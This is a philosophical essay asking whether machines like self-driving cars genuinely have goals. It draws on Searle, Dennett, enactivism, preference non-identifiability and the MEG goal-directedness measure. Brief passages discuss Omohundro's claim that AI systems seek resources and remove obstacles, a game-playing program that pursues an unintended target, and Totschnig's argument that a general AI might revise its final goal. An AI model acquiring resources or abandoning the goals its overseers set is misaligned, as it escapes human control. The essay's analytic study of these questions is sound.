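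Like the torpedo and unlike an avalanche, the missile corrects its course if you run sideways. That is a good reason to have a word for what such machines do, and most people use "goal". The Future of Life Institute uses the word "in the narrow sense of exhibiting goal-oriented behavior", because the simplest explanation of the missile's behaviour is that it has an aim. The argument is unnecessary for anyone who accepts this sense, and a reader who rejects it can agree that the missile is dangerous but still deny that it has a goal.

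Russell's version avoids some of this difficulty because his claim is mainly about behaviour. He says that "no behavior has consciousness as a prerequisite", and that a dangerous machine would threaten us because it was competent. For the same reason, he thinks films in which machines mysteriously become conscious and start to hate people miss the point. If feelings did change what a program did, the change would appear when the code ran, and anyone who had analysed the code properly would already have allowed for it.

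Both writers establish that once we know what a machine will do, whether it is conscious makes no difference to the danger. This is weaker than the claim that goals need no consciousness, but it matters for safety, because engineers can worry about a fleet of cars that pursues the wrong objective without first solving the problem of consciousness. Russell adds in an endnote, however, that experience would certainly affect the moral consideration we owe to machines, so somebody deciding whether to scrap a car would have a very good reason to care whether it is conscious.

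### Could anything be a goal for a system that feels nothing?

The most developed argument that goals require consciousness concerns *intentionality*, the philosophers' term for how a thought or desire is about something. A desire to reach the station, for example, is about the station. If only conscious beings can have states that are really about things, then the car cannot really have the station as its goal.

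In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle defends what he calls the *connection principle*, which holds that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it is the sort of state that could become conscious. He starts from the fact that we want things under some descriptions and not others. A woman may want to go to the station without wanting to go to the ugliest building in town, even if they are the same building. Searle thinks an observer who could see only her movements and her brain cells could not tell these desires apart, because both lead her to the same door. But when the desire is conscious, she knows which one she has. He concludes that an unconscious desire can be for the station, under that description, only because she could become conscious of it in that form.

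The principle handles many ordinary cases well. A passenger who falls asleep in a taxi still wants to reach the station, because she would think of it if she woke. Her liver has no desire to clean her blood, because nothing in a liver could become a conscious thought. A self-driving car is like the liver in this respect. The coordinates in its memory fit both "the station" and "the ugliest building", and the car has no experience that could make one description rather than the other its goal.

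Functionalists disagree. *Functionalism* is the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it, how it combines with other states and what it leads the system to do. They would point out that two descriptions of one place can come to refer to different places. Suppose the city moves its station to a new site and leaves the old building standing. A robotaxi that stores its destination as "Central Station" and looks it up on the latest map will go to the new site. A robotaxi that stores only the coordinates will go to the old building. The two cars are organised differently, and an engineer can find that difference without asking what either car experiences. Similarly, if Searle's observer could see what the woman would do in such cases, he could tell many of her desires apart.

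This reply may not cover every pair of descriptions. Anything with three straight sides also has three angles, so a search for one would find the same things as a search for the other, however the world changed. A machine might still do the two searches differently, by counting sides or counting corners, but it is less clear that such details capture everything a person means. Searle, however, needs the stronger claim that a system's organisation can never determine the description under which it pursues something, and the example of the moved station counts against that.

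Horgan and Tienson (2002) defend *phenomenal intentionality*, the view that what an experience is like is enough to give it some of its content, in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality*. Imagine a brain in a vat, fed signals by a computer, whose experiences exactly match those of a woman on her way to the station. The brain has never been near a station, yet it seems to itself to see a platform and to want to catch a train. If it really has such thoughts, their content cannot come from dealings with actual trains, which leaves experience as the obvious source.

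This lets the view avoid the circularity objection to defining goals by representation. If someone asks why a conscious being's thought is about the station and not the car park beside it, the explanation can stop at what that being has in mind. Unconscious states then need another source of content. In *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), Uriah Kriegel proposes that they have whatever content an ideal interpreter would assign to them. On that proposal, a car could have a goal, but only in a secondary way, through a conscious interpreter's judgement.

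Functionalists can reply that even a person's experience does not fully determine her goals. Suppose two stations in different cities look and feel exactly alike. Travellers heading to different stations may then have the same experiences. Which station a traveller is heading for depends on her connections to the world, such as the ticket she bought, the street she is on and the place she asked the way to. Horgan and Tienson accept that some content depends on such links. The goal of reaching a particular station seems to be content of that sort, and a robotaxi has similar links through its map and satellite positioning. Perhaps experience gives the traveller a grasp of what a station is that the car lacks. The car's goal would then be less rich than hers, but it would not follow that the car has no goal.

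David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for arguing that science has not explained consciousness, has tried to separate the question of whether a system has goals from the question of whether it is conscious. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that researchers explain what AI systems do in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing something, wanting it to be true or thinking it likely. One of his aims is "thought logging", which means recording a system's attitudes over time. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), he suggests terms that do not prejudge whether such attitudes are genuine. A system has a *quasi-desire* for an outcome if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that desires the outcome, and a *quasi-belief* works in the same way.

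In Chalmers's terms, a robotaxi that takes another exit when the police close the usual one plausibly has a quasi-desire to reach the station and a quasi-belief that the next exit leads there. Searle could accept this and insist that real desires are something else. He and Chalmers would then agree about everything that helps to predict the car. Chalmers's terms do not refute Searle's connection principle, but they make it harder to see why the principle would matter to an engineer. It would matter elsewhere, for example in deciding whether frustrating a quasi-desire wrongs anybody.

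### Wanting as a kind of feeling

A third view holds that wanting something is fundamentally a matter of feeling drawn to it, being pleased at the thought of getting it, and minding if one does not. Bruiger takes a similar position. He argues that organisms constantly value things as good or bad for them, that feeling is the conscious experience of this valuing, and that it forms the basis of all their thinking. He considers talk of an AI's goals a convenient shorthand that attributes to the program a meaning that comes from the programmer's mind.

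Two imaginary cases make the view attractive. Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) describes a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. He does not want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good in having the radio on. He is simply in a state that makes him do it. Many readers are reluctant to say that he wants the radios on, although he reliably turns them on. Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes the opposite case, beings rooted to the ground who cannot act at all but care a great deal about the weather. They hope for sun and are disappointed when it rains. If these beings have desires and the radio man does not want the radios on, then desire must be something other than a tendency to act. A car that heads for the station but would not mind if it never arrived looks much like the radio man.

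Brain research suggests that pursuing a reward and enjoying it can occur separately in real animals as well. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in a review of the role of the brain chemical dopamine in reward, describe rats that had lost almost all their dopamine. The rats made no effort to get food and would starve if nobody fed them. But when researchers put sugar in their mouths, they licked their lips as healthy rats do, so they still seemed to like it. The reverse seems to happen in addiction, when people go to great lengths for a drug they no longer enjoy.

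These findings support the functionalist more than his opponent. If liking and pursuing depend on different processes, then pleasure is not what makes an animal pursue something. "Desire" may well refer partly to the feeling, in which case it would be wrong to say that the car desires to reach the station. But an addict who no longer feels the pleasure plainly still has a goal in the minimal sense. A defender of the feeling view could answer that the addict still feels a craving. That is usually true, but the claim is then about craving rather than pleasure, and the defender would have to show that craving is felt in every case of pursuit. Such a strong claim is hard to maintain, since Bruiger himself says that most of the mind's operations are not conscious.

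The radio man is also stranger than the car. He does one thing to one kind of object, with no further purpose. If he found the shops closed, travelled to the next town for a battery, and then borrowed one from a neighbour when that failed, it would be much harder to deny that he had the goal of getting the radio to play. We might still say he had no reason to do it.

### From goals back to feelings

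People who accept that a machine has goals sometimes conclude that it must feel something. Goals and feelings are closely linked in humans. Tegmark describes feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain as how we perceive rules of thumb that evolution gave us because following them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. When we see another creature work hard to get food, we naturally assume it is hungry.

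A self-driving car's behavior doesn't show that it is conscious, whether or not having a goal requires experience. If goals don't require experience, the car can have the goal of reaching the station and feel nothing. If they do, watching it drive to the station isn't enough to show that it has a goal, because we would first have to find out whether it was conscious.

Goal-directed behaviour can still be evidence of sentience. In *Pain Experience in Hermit Crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon a less preferred type of shell than a preferred one. They seemed to be weighing the shock against the value of the shell, as one would expect of an animal in pain, and this is hard to explain as a simple reflex.

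A planner also makes trade-offs, as it did between danger and discomfort when the cyclist wobbled. This tells us little about whether the car is sentient, because the engineers wrote danger and discomfort into the formula, so the planner would make the trade-off either way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we give a creature a 1% chance of being sentient, and that 80% of sentient creatures and 20% of non-sentient ones would make trade-offs like the crab's. Seeing the trade-off should raise our estimate to 0.8 × 0.01 ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99), or about 4%, because sentience makes the behaviour more likely. For the car, the 80% and 20% both become 100%, so the estimate stays at 1%.

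This is compatible with Butlin and colleagues including goal pursuit on their list of indicators of consciousness. They drew the indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and meant researchers to consider them together. An indicator strengthens the case that a system is conscious if one of those theories is right that it contributes to consciousness, but pursuing goals adds little when the system has few of the other indicators. If Waymo's engineers doubled the weight on passenger comfort, the cars would brake more gently, but nobody would have a new reason to think that the cars disliked hard stops.

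## Are goals only attributed to machines by people?

Someone can accept that goals don't require experience and still object that the car's goal comes from us. This objection has two versions, and an answer to one may not answer the other. Some critics think a robotaxi's goal of reaching the station is real but belongs to the passenger and the company, just as the goal expressed in a shopping list belongs to whoever wrote it. Others think the goal exists only in an observer's description, as when a child says that a cloud is chasing the moon.

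### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas, in an essay on cybernetics included in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), accused Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow of confusing *serving* a purpose with *having* one. A torpedo that uses feedback to home in on a ship serves the navy's purpose better than one that can only go straight, but the purpose is still the navy's.

Jonas thought that machines lack purposes of their own because they lack needs. An organism has to keep taking in food and rebuilding itself to stay in existence, so it has a stake in what happens to it. A machine exists whether or not it is running. A robotaxi can stand in a depot for a month with a flat battery and still be the same car.

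According to *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas held that our grounds for believing in purposes come from lived experience, not from scientific explanation. That would take us back to the dispute about consciousness. Philosophers in the later school of *enactivism*, which explains the mind through how organisms sustain themselves, have tried to state his point about need without relying on experience.

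Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without an observer having to define the boundary. It must actively regulate its interactions with those surroundings. It must do so according to norms that come from its own organisation. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails the second condition, because the mother supplies the warmth, even though it is good for the kitten. A Parkinson's tremor fails the third, because the movement comes from the patient but does not follow any norm of hers. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three, because it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement, and will fall apart if it does not find enough to eat.

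A robotaxi has trouble meeting the first condition. In the Austin school bus incident, the car sent a question to a remote assistant and acted on the answer. Whether the assistant, the map and the phone network belong to the driving system or to its surroundings depends on why we are asking. The car regulates how it interacts with traffic, but it fails the third condition because engineers set its standards. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat "optimization according to an externally fixed function" as a model of agency, and that phrase fairly describes a planner.

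Barandiaran and colleagues think that being alive is enough for agency but leave open whether it is necessary, although enactivists can sound as if they think only living things have goals of their own. Processes other than metabolism, such as habits and patterns of brain activity, might also sustain one another, and they think robots might one day be organised in this way. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) argues that goals take the place of equilibria in such self-sustaining systems. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but a bacterium has to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings to live.

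A robotaxi that drives itself to a charger whenever its battery runs low helps to keep itself running, but its parts still do not make or repair one another. A fleet that spent its fares on electricity, tyres and repairs, and that broke down for good if it carried too few passengers, would come much closer to meeting the enactivist conditions. But its cars could find their way to the station with exactly the same code as before, so the fleet would have gained a stake in arriving but no new ability to steer there.

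People also pursue goals that work against their own survival. A hunger striker pursues a goal of her own while her body wastes away. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this because they accept norms that belong to a person's psychological or cultural life. But then the threat of death, which made the bacterium a convincing example, is no longer essential to having goals. They also have to explain why an engineered objective could not become part of a system's own organisation.

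### "Has no goals: we have"

Jan Broersen applies the objection to AI programs generally in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post on the blog of the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project. People write the algorithm and define its *search space*, the set of options it looks through, which for a chess program is the game of chess. Broersen writes that the program "has no goals: we have". He thinks this is true whether the program uses written rules, neural networks or evolutionary methods. He allows that talk of an AI's goals is useful to designers, but thinks it is probably not truthful.

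Broersen mainly argues against the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who claimed that even a chess program might acquire resources or remove obstacles to win. Broersen replies that the program's goal has no meaning outside chess, so no amount of computing power would lead it to try anything else. Similarly, the planner that Veer and colleagues built chooses only among driving manoeuvres, so it cannot consider bribing the police officer who has closed the exit.

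This is a good argument about what a narrow program can do, but it does not show that the program has no goal. Suppose two chess programs search through the same moves, but one picks the moves most likely to win and the other picks the moves most likely to lose. Anyone could tell them apart after a few games. People defined the same search space for both, so it cannot explain the difference. The programs differ in the outcome their choices lead to.

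Broersen could answer that people chose those outcomes as well, which is true of the chess programs but not of every system. Nobody wanted the program in the coin game to head for the right-hand end of the level. If only people have goals, then nobody had the goal that best predicts where the character runs.

### Autonomy

The same dispute arises over the word "autonomous". SAE International has advised against using it since the first edition of its driving-automation standard in 2014, according to SAE Update (2022). One reason, given by ANSI (2018), the US standards institute, is that even highly independent vehicles will need to communicate and cooperate with outside entities. But human drivers also rely on road signs, traffic reports and other people's signals, so depending on others does not by itself show that a driver has no goals. SAE International gives another reason, which is more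 relevant to whether a car's goals are its own. "Autonomous" can mean self-governing, and even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users.

In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it can choose suitable actions without human guidance, and they assume that somebody has already fixed its purpose. Philosophers often mean something stronger, the capacity to decide for oneself what to pursue. A robotaxi that finds a way round a closed exit is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but to be autonomous in the philosophers' sense it would have to be able to decide that driving people to stations was not worth doing.

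Many writers on advanced AI think that no rational machine would change its final goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already has, and by that standard giving up the goal is almost always a mistake. Totschnig argues instead that a machine with a general understanding of the world and itself might well change its final goal, because how it understands the goal, and whether it considers the goal valid, depend on what it believes about everything else. Suppose such a machine has the goal of taking a passenger home, and then learns that her house burned down last night. It has to work out what "home" now means, and perhaps why anyone wanted it to take her there. Totschnig does not claim that anyone can build such a machine today, and he uses self-driving cars as an example of a weaker kind of autonomy.

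If only chosen goals counted as a person's own, people would have few. Nobody chooses to want food, and many ambitions come from parents. But adults can often question goals they did not choose. A cab driver can refuse a fare or quit driving.

In *Autonomy*, Wheeler uses an analysis by the philosopher Margaret Boden to treat this kind of independence as partly a matter of degree. A system is more autonomous if its own past has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, if those mechanisms organise themselves instead of following an outside design, and if the system can examine and change them. A robotaxi with a trained network scores a little on the first measure, although an individual car has no learning history of its own if the company trains one network and installs it in every car. The robotaxi scores low on the second measure and close to zero on the third. Wheeler thinks a fully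 autonomous agent must also form its own plan for its life and revise it in the light of experience.

A robotaxi is therefore far from autonomous in the philosophers' sense. But a system can be very good at reaching the goals it has been given even if it is bad at choosing goals, and none of Boden's measures covers how well it reaches them.

### Where a goal comes from and where it works

Suppose a passenger orders a trip to the station, decides halfway there that she would rather go home, and falls asleep before she can change the destination. The car continues to the station, and if the police close the usual exit, it takes the next one. Neither the passenger's wishes nor the company's explain this, because she now wants to go home and the company wants its cars to go wherever passengers want. To predict the next turn, we have to know the destination stored in the car. A fork, by contrast,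 does not keep lifting food after the diner loses her appetite.

The goal's origin explains why "Central Station" is in the car's memory, but the car turns left because of how the goal operates now. An objection about the origin therefore does not undermine this explanation of the turn.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed this point with a story in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). In the story, you want to live in the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen in a capsule and build a large robot to protect it. For centuries, the robot will have to find energy, avoid dangers and compete with other robots, with nobody awake to advise it, so you design it to make its own plans as conditions change. It may make plans that you would never have thought of, or would have disliked.

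A critic may say that all of the robot's goals are really yours, since you built it to keep you safe. Dennett replies that the same reasoning would mean our goals aren't really ours. On a familiar description of evolution, our bodies are machines that helped our ancestors' genes survive. If a robot's goals belong to the person it was built to preserve, then ours belong to our genes, which hardly anyone accepts.

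The comparison has a weakness, because the robot's builder wanted something and genes never did. Jonas could say that the robot's goals already belong to its builder, whereas ours did not belong to anyone before us. But this does not explain why a goal that came from a mind should be less real than one that came from a mindless process. If a mother raises her daughter to become a doctor, the mother's ambition can become the daughter's own.

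Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, takes a middle position. He thinks it makes sense to attribute fairly sophisticated agency to automated cars, but he denies that they act independently of people. In his view, they collaborate with people, who start, supervise and manage the activity. Waymo's school bus recall fits this description. The cars decided when to pull away, but the company had set their priorities and changed them when the results were unacceptable.

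Nyholm aims to work out who is responsible when an automated car harms someone. If the car acted alone, there might be nobody to blame, because we cannot sensibly punish a car. If the car was part of a human enterprise, we can ask which of the people involved should answer for the harm.

Even if people supervise the car, they may not be collaborating with it. Two people carrying a sofa together each know that the other is trying to get it through the door, and each adjusts to help. A robotaxi may not represent its passenger as someone with a plan. If so, it might be better to call the car an instrument and hold people responsible for it as we do for other dangerous tools. This disagreement matters for the theory of responsibility, but both sides can accept that the car steers towards the station.

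The objection about ownership is right that the car did not choose its destination, cannot ask whether the trip is worth making, and loses nothing if it never arrives. These are good reasons to think that cancelling a trip does not wrong the car, and to blame people when the car causes harm. They would also be good reasons to deny that the car has a goal if having one required caring about the result. But the minimal sense of "goal" does not require that, so the car can have a goal that people gave it.

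### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

The other objection is that the car has no goal for anyone to own. John Searle, whose connection principle ties mental states to consciousness, compares three sentences in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Someone who says "I am thirsty" reports a real desire, which has *intrinsic* intentionality because it is about water whatever anybody else thinks. The French sentence "J'ai soif" means "I am thirsty" only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. "My lawn is thirsty" describes a lawn that behaves *as if* it wanted water. Searle insists that as-if intentionality is not a weaker kind of intentionality, because the lawn does not want anything.

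A robotaxi seems to involve both derived and as-if intentionality. The label "Central Station" on its map is about the station because people made the map and use it that way, so the label's intentionality is derived. If we say that the car wants to reach the station, Searle would call that as-if intentionality. He warns that if we took as-if intentionality seriously, we would have to attribute minds to everything, including water running down a hill, which behaves as if it were cleverly looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

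Experiments on how people interpret moving objects appear to support his warning. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with an opening in it. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened, and only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Most of the others wrote about people who chased, fought or hid from each other.

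For *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior* (2018), Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke showed volunteers pictures and short descriptions of traffic behaviour by cars with or without a human driver. The volunteers rated how intentional the behaviour was and how plausible they found different explanations of it. They saw the driverless cars' behaviour as goal-directed and distinguished between intentional and unintentional behaviour. They also explained the cars' behaviour much as they explained human driving, though they agreed with one another less about the driverless cars. The study shows that people find goals a natural way to explain such behaviour, but it cannot show whether they meant this literally or were right.

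People do not always prefer explanations that mention mental states. For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues showed volunteers picture stories about a childlike robot. Each story came with two explanations, one mechanical and one that mentioned mental states, and the volunteers moved a slider towards the one they preferred. On average they placed it slightly nearer the mechanical explanation, although their answers varied a good deal between people and between stories.

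Irrelevant details can also affect these judgements. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put people in a driving simulator with an automated car. For some people, the car had a name, a gender and a human voice. They attributed more of a mind to the car and trusted it more than people whose car drove the same way without these features. A voice does not change what a car steers towards, so people were judging the car partly on features irrelevant to its goals.

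But we are somewhat selective about where we see goals. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed one-year-olds a film of a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, which suggests that the jump surprised them. They seem to have expected the circle to take the most direct route available, even though they had never seen it go straight across.

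None of this shows that machine goals are imaginary, because people who sometimes see a goal where there is none can still be right in other cases. The experiments do show that we can't use our impression of a goal as evidence for one. We have to check whether the goal continues to predict behaviour when circumstances change. The triangles fail this check because the film runs the same way every time. If someone held a ruler across the screen, a triangle would pass straight behind it. A robotaxi, by contrast, changes its route when its exit is closed.

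### One car, three goals

A deeper problem would remain even if we could watch the car in every possible situation. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes this problem in the context of how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them. People make mistakes, so a man who keeps smoking may want to smoke, or he may want to stop and keep failing. To infer his goal, we have to assume something about how well he pursues it.

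Suppose that *g* is a goal, written as a score for each outcome, and that *d* is a decision method, which takes a goal and produces behaviour. The result is the system's policy, π:

*d*(*g*) = π

We can observe π, but we want to know *g*. Many different pairs of *d* and *g* produce the same π, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 10.

Take a car that always brakes when a pedestrian is in front of it. At least three readings fit:

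| Reading | Score for braking | Score for driving on | Decision method |
|---|---|---|---|
| It competently seeks the pedestrian's safety | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest score |
| It incompetently seeks to hit the pedestrian | −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest score |
| It wants nothing and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Ignore the scores and brake for pedestrians |

On every reading the car brakes. The trick in the second row works for any scoring formula, because multiplying every score by −1 turns the highest score into the lowest. The trick in the third row is even more general, because if the decision method ignores the scores, we can attribute any goal to the car, such as painting the moon blue, and it will still brake.

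Collecting more data does not help, because π already covers what the car would do in every situation. This limits what we can learn by changing the circumstances and seeing which outcome the car keeps reaching. By moving the coin, the researchers showed that the program was not competently pursuing it, but they did not rule out that the program was pursuing the coin with a decision method that confused coins with right-hand walls.

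The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work either. Computer scientists measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The program for the second reading is hardly longer than the program for the first, since it only adds two changes of sign. The third reading is also about as simple as any reading can be. If *K* stands for this measure of complexity, then

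*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*d*, *g*) + *c*

where *c* is the small fixed cost of an instruction to apply *d* to *g*. In other words, anyone who has a short description of a goal and a decision method already has a short description of the behaviour they produce. The rule that merely lists the behaviour can therefore never be much more complex than the best explanation in terms of goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need further assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that observation and simplicity cannot supply them.

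The proof is sound, but its three readings cast doubt on machine goals to different degrees. The toy formula for the wobbling cyclist gave high numbers to dangerous paths, and the planner chose the path with the lowest number. Someone could describe that planner as seeking danger and always failing, but an engineer would call this a perverse way of saying that it avoids danger. She could rewrite the code to maximise safety instead of minimising danger, and every car in the fleet would drive the same way. The first two readings therefore describe the same car in two notations. If a goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour is organised to bring about, the decision method is part of that organisation, and the car has the goal of keeping pedestrians safe under either notation.

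The third reading may describe a different car, in which "pedestrian" is connected directly to "brake", the way blue is connected to the laser in Alexander's robot. Even if this car behaves exactly like one that compares outcomes, we may be able to tell them apart by looking inside. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is only about what can be inferred from the policy.

Milder versions of the problem cause more practical trouble. Suppose a car brakes in time for 99 out of 100 pedestrians by day but only 90 out of 100 at night. It may give pedestrians the same weight at all hours but detect them poorly in the dark. Or it may detect them well but give them less weight at night, because the human drivers it learned from were less careful then. Either flaw could produce the same braking record, but engineers would need to fix the first with a better camera and the second with a different objective.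 They can start to tell the two apart if they can find out whether the software detected the pedestrians it failed to brake for.

### Real patterns

Dennett's work suggests a reply to the claim that goals exist only in a description. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we work out the effects of forces and currents. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what is rational given them. For example, we can predict that a robotaxi will take the next exit if the police close the usual one.

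In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett asks whether the beliefs and desires we attribute to things really exist. He starts with grids of black and white dots. If the dots are random, the only way to describe a grid exactly is to list every dot. If they form stripes with some specks of noise, it is enough to describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Dennett holds that a pattern exists whenever some description is shorter than the full list. Someone may have to notice the stripes to use that description, but the stripes are there before anyone notices them.

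The same idea applies to a fleet of robotaxis. Suppose the fleet makes 1,000 trips of 20 turns each, or 20,000 turns in all. If the rule "Each car takes the fastest open road to its stored address" correctly gives 19,000 of those turns, we need to list only the 1,000 exceptions. The rule also helps us predict tomorrow's trips, which a list of today's turns does not.

Dennett's other example answers the complaint that a machine only follows its program. In the Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid, each cell turns on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours. One can build a working computer out of these cells and have it play chess. Someone could predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell, over and over, but could predict the chess game far more quickly, with some risk of error, by asking which move would be best for the computer's side. The pattern in the chess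 is real even though each cell only follows its rule.

This also separates the car from Searle's running water. Saying that water "wants to reach the bottom" doesn't help us predict anything beyond what we can predict from "water flows downhill", and taking it literally leads to a wrong prediction. A stream that runs into a hollow stays there, even if climbing a few centimetres would let it continue to the sea, whereas a robotaxi will drive away from the station for a kilometre to reach a freeway entrance.

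A sceptic may answer that this only shows how limited we are, because a being that could calculate the path of every atom would not need the intentional stance to know where the car will go. Dennett replies to this kind of objection that such a being could predict each turn the car makes, but unless it noticed the pattern, it would not see that thousands of other sequences of turns would have ended at the same place, or what they had in common.

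Dennett's criterion gives no reason to prefer "seeks safety competently" over "seeks collisions incompetently", because both lead to the same predictions. Dennett accepts that two descriptions may sometimes work equally well, and that there may then be no further fact about which is correct. His criterion also makes goals a matter of degree, since some patterns contain more noise than others. Observers may differ in how much noise they accept, so critics such as Rajcic and Søgaard can still deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

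Dennett did not think that attributing goals to a machine in this way made it an agent in the fullest sense. *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019) described the AI systems of the time as tools, not colleagues. He wrote that they did not yet have the goals or the capacity for self-criticism needed to reflect on "their own thinking and their own goals". He denied that they were agents at all, because reasons could not move them. He also warned of a very strong urge to attribute humanlike thought to them.

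These remarks seem to conflict with Dennett's earlier work only if there is a single kind of goal. A robotaxi's behaviour can fit the pattern of heading for the station even if the car cannot consider a reason for staying at home. Dennett also thought that a robot could not make a credible promise, because people could restore its software from a copy, so it would have little to lose. This objection is close to Jonas's complaint that nothing is at stake for a machine. It concerns what the robot could be held responsible for, not what its behaviour is organised to bring about.

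The sceptic is right that behaviour alone never picks out a single goal, and that any claim about a goal relies on some assumption about how the system chooses. But once an observer makes a reasonable assumption, the system's behaviour limits which goals she can attribute to it. If she predicts that the car is going to the museum and it drives to the station by three different routes on three different days, her prediction will be wrong each time.

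## Can tests show that a system has a goal?

An observer who assumes that a robotaxi is heading for the station can predict its turn at each fork in the road and count how often the prediction is right. Researchers have turned this idea into formal measures of how well a goal predicts what a system does. Others have looked inside trained networks for a goal, or at least a plan.

### Keeping score at a fork

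*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott and colleagues, defines a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). Its example is a mouse that can go towards some cheese or away from it, but the arithmetic is the same for a car at a fork. Suppose the passenger's destination is down the left road on half of the trips and down the right road on the other half, and the car takes the road to the destination 80% of the time.

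The first step is to choose a candidate goal and write it as a score for each outcome. Here the passenger's road gets +1 and the other road gets −1.

The next step is to predict how a car with this goal would behave. A car can have a destination and still take wrong turns, so MEG makes a separate prediction for each success rate, from always wrong to always right. Many patterns of behaviour would give a success rate of 80%. The car might always be right when the destination is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. MEG uses the prediction with the most *entropy*, meaning the most random one that still reaches that success rate. Here, that prediction gives the car an 80% chance of taking the passenger's road whichever side it is on. A more specific prediction would assume something about the car that does not follow from its goal.

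For a single choice between these two roads, all the predictions have the form

probability of taking the passenger's road = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

where β stands for competence. When β is 0, the probability is 50%. When β is about 0.69, it is 80%, and as β grows it approaches 100%. A negative β describes a car that is wrong more often than right.

The last step is to find the prediction that fits best and measure how far it beats guessing. Each prediction earns the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the car actually did. In general,

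MEG = max over *m* of the average of Σ [log *m*(choice) − log(1/*n*)]

where *m* is one of the predictions, *m*(choice) is the probability it gave to the car's choice, and *n* is the number of options. The sum covers all the car's decisions, and the average is over its actual behaviour. The 80% prediction fits our car best and earns 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss earns log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19.

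| How often the car takes the passenger's road | Best-fitting β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Never | −∞ | 0.69 |

MEG gives a car that always takes the wrong road the same score as one that always takes the right road. It measures how unlikely it is that the car's results are an accident. A student who gets every question wrong in a long true-or-false test must know the answers, and a car that avoids the passenger's road every time must be responding to where that road is. MEG cannot distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it, because multiplying the value of every outcome by −1 leaves MEG unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance could fix this.

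The scores add up over a trip. A car that takes the correct road at ten forks in a row gets 6.9, meaning its choices are about 1,000 times as probable if it is heading for the destination as if it is choosing at random. A high score can therefore reflect a long trip as well as a strong tendency, so MEG is best read as an amount of evidence.

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system was pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid, where a program had to reach a target area while the wind pushed it towards a cliff. The best possible behaviour scored 37.8 with one target square, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Similarly, a car that stops at the right door gives us more reason to think it was trying to get there than a car that ends up somewhere in the right city.

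Another of their results concerns subgoals. Suppose the car can affect whether the passenger catches her train only through its arrival time at the station. The car will then score at least as high for its arrival time as for the passenger catching the train, so MEG cannot show which of the two it pursues for its own sake. To find out, we would have to break the link between them, for example by cancelling the train and checking whether the car still hurries.

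The choice of what to measure matters even more. A car that turns left at every fork scores 0 for taking the passenger's road but gets the maximum for being on the left-hand road. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a system's effects on the world rather than its actions. But an observer who doesn't think of the right effect will get a low score for a system that is steering towards it very well.

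### Agent or device?

MEG compares a goal with random choice, but a car that isn't pursuing a goal need not be choosing at random. It could be following a simple rule, as the blue-minimising robot does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare a goal with rules of this kind. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. If we think at the start that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

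P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

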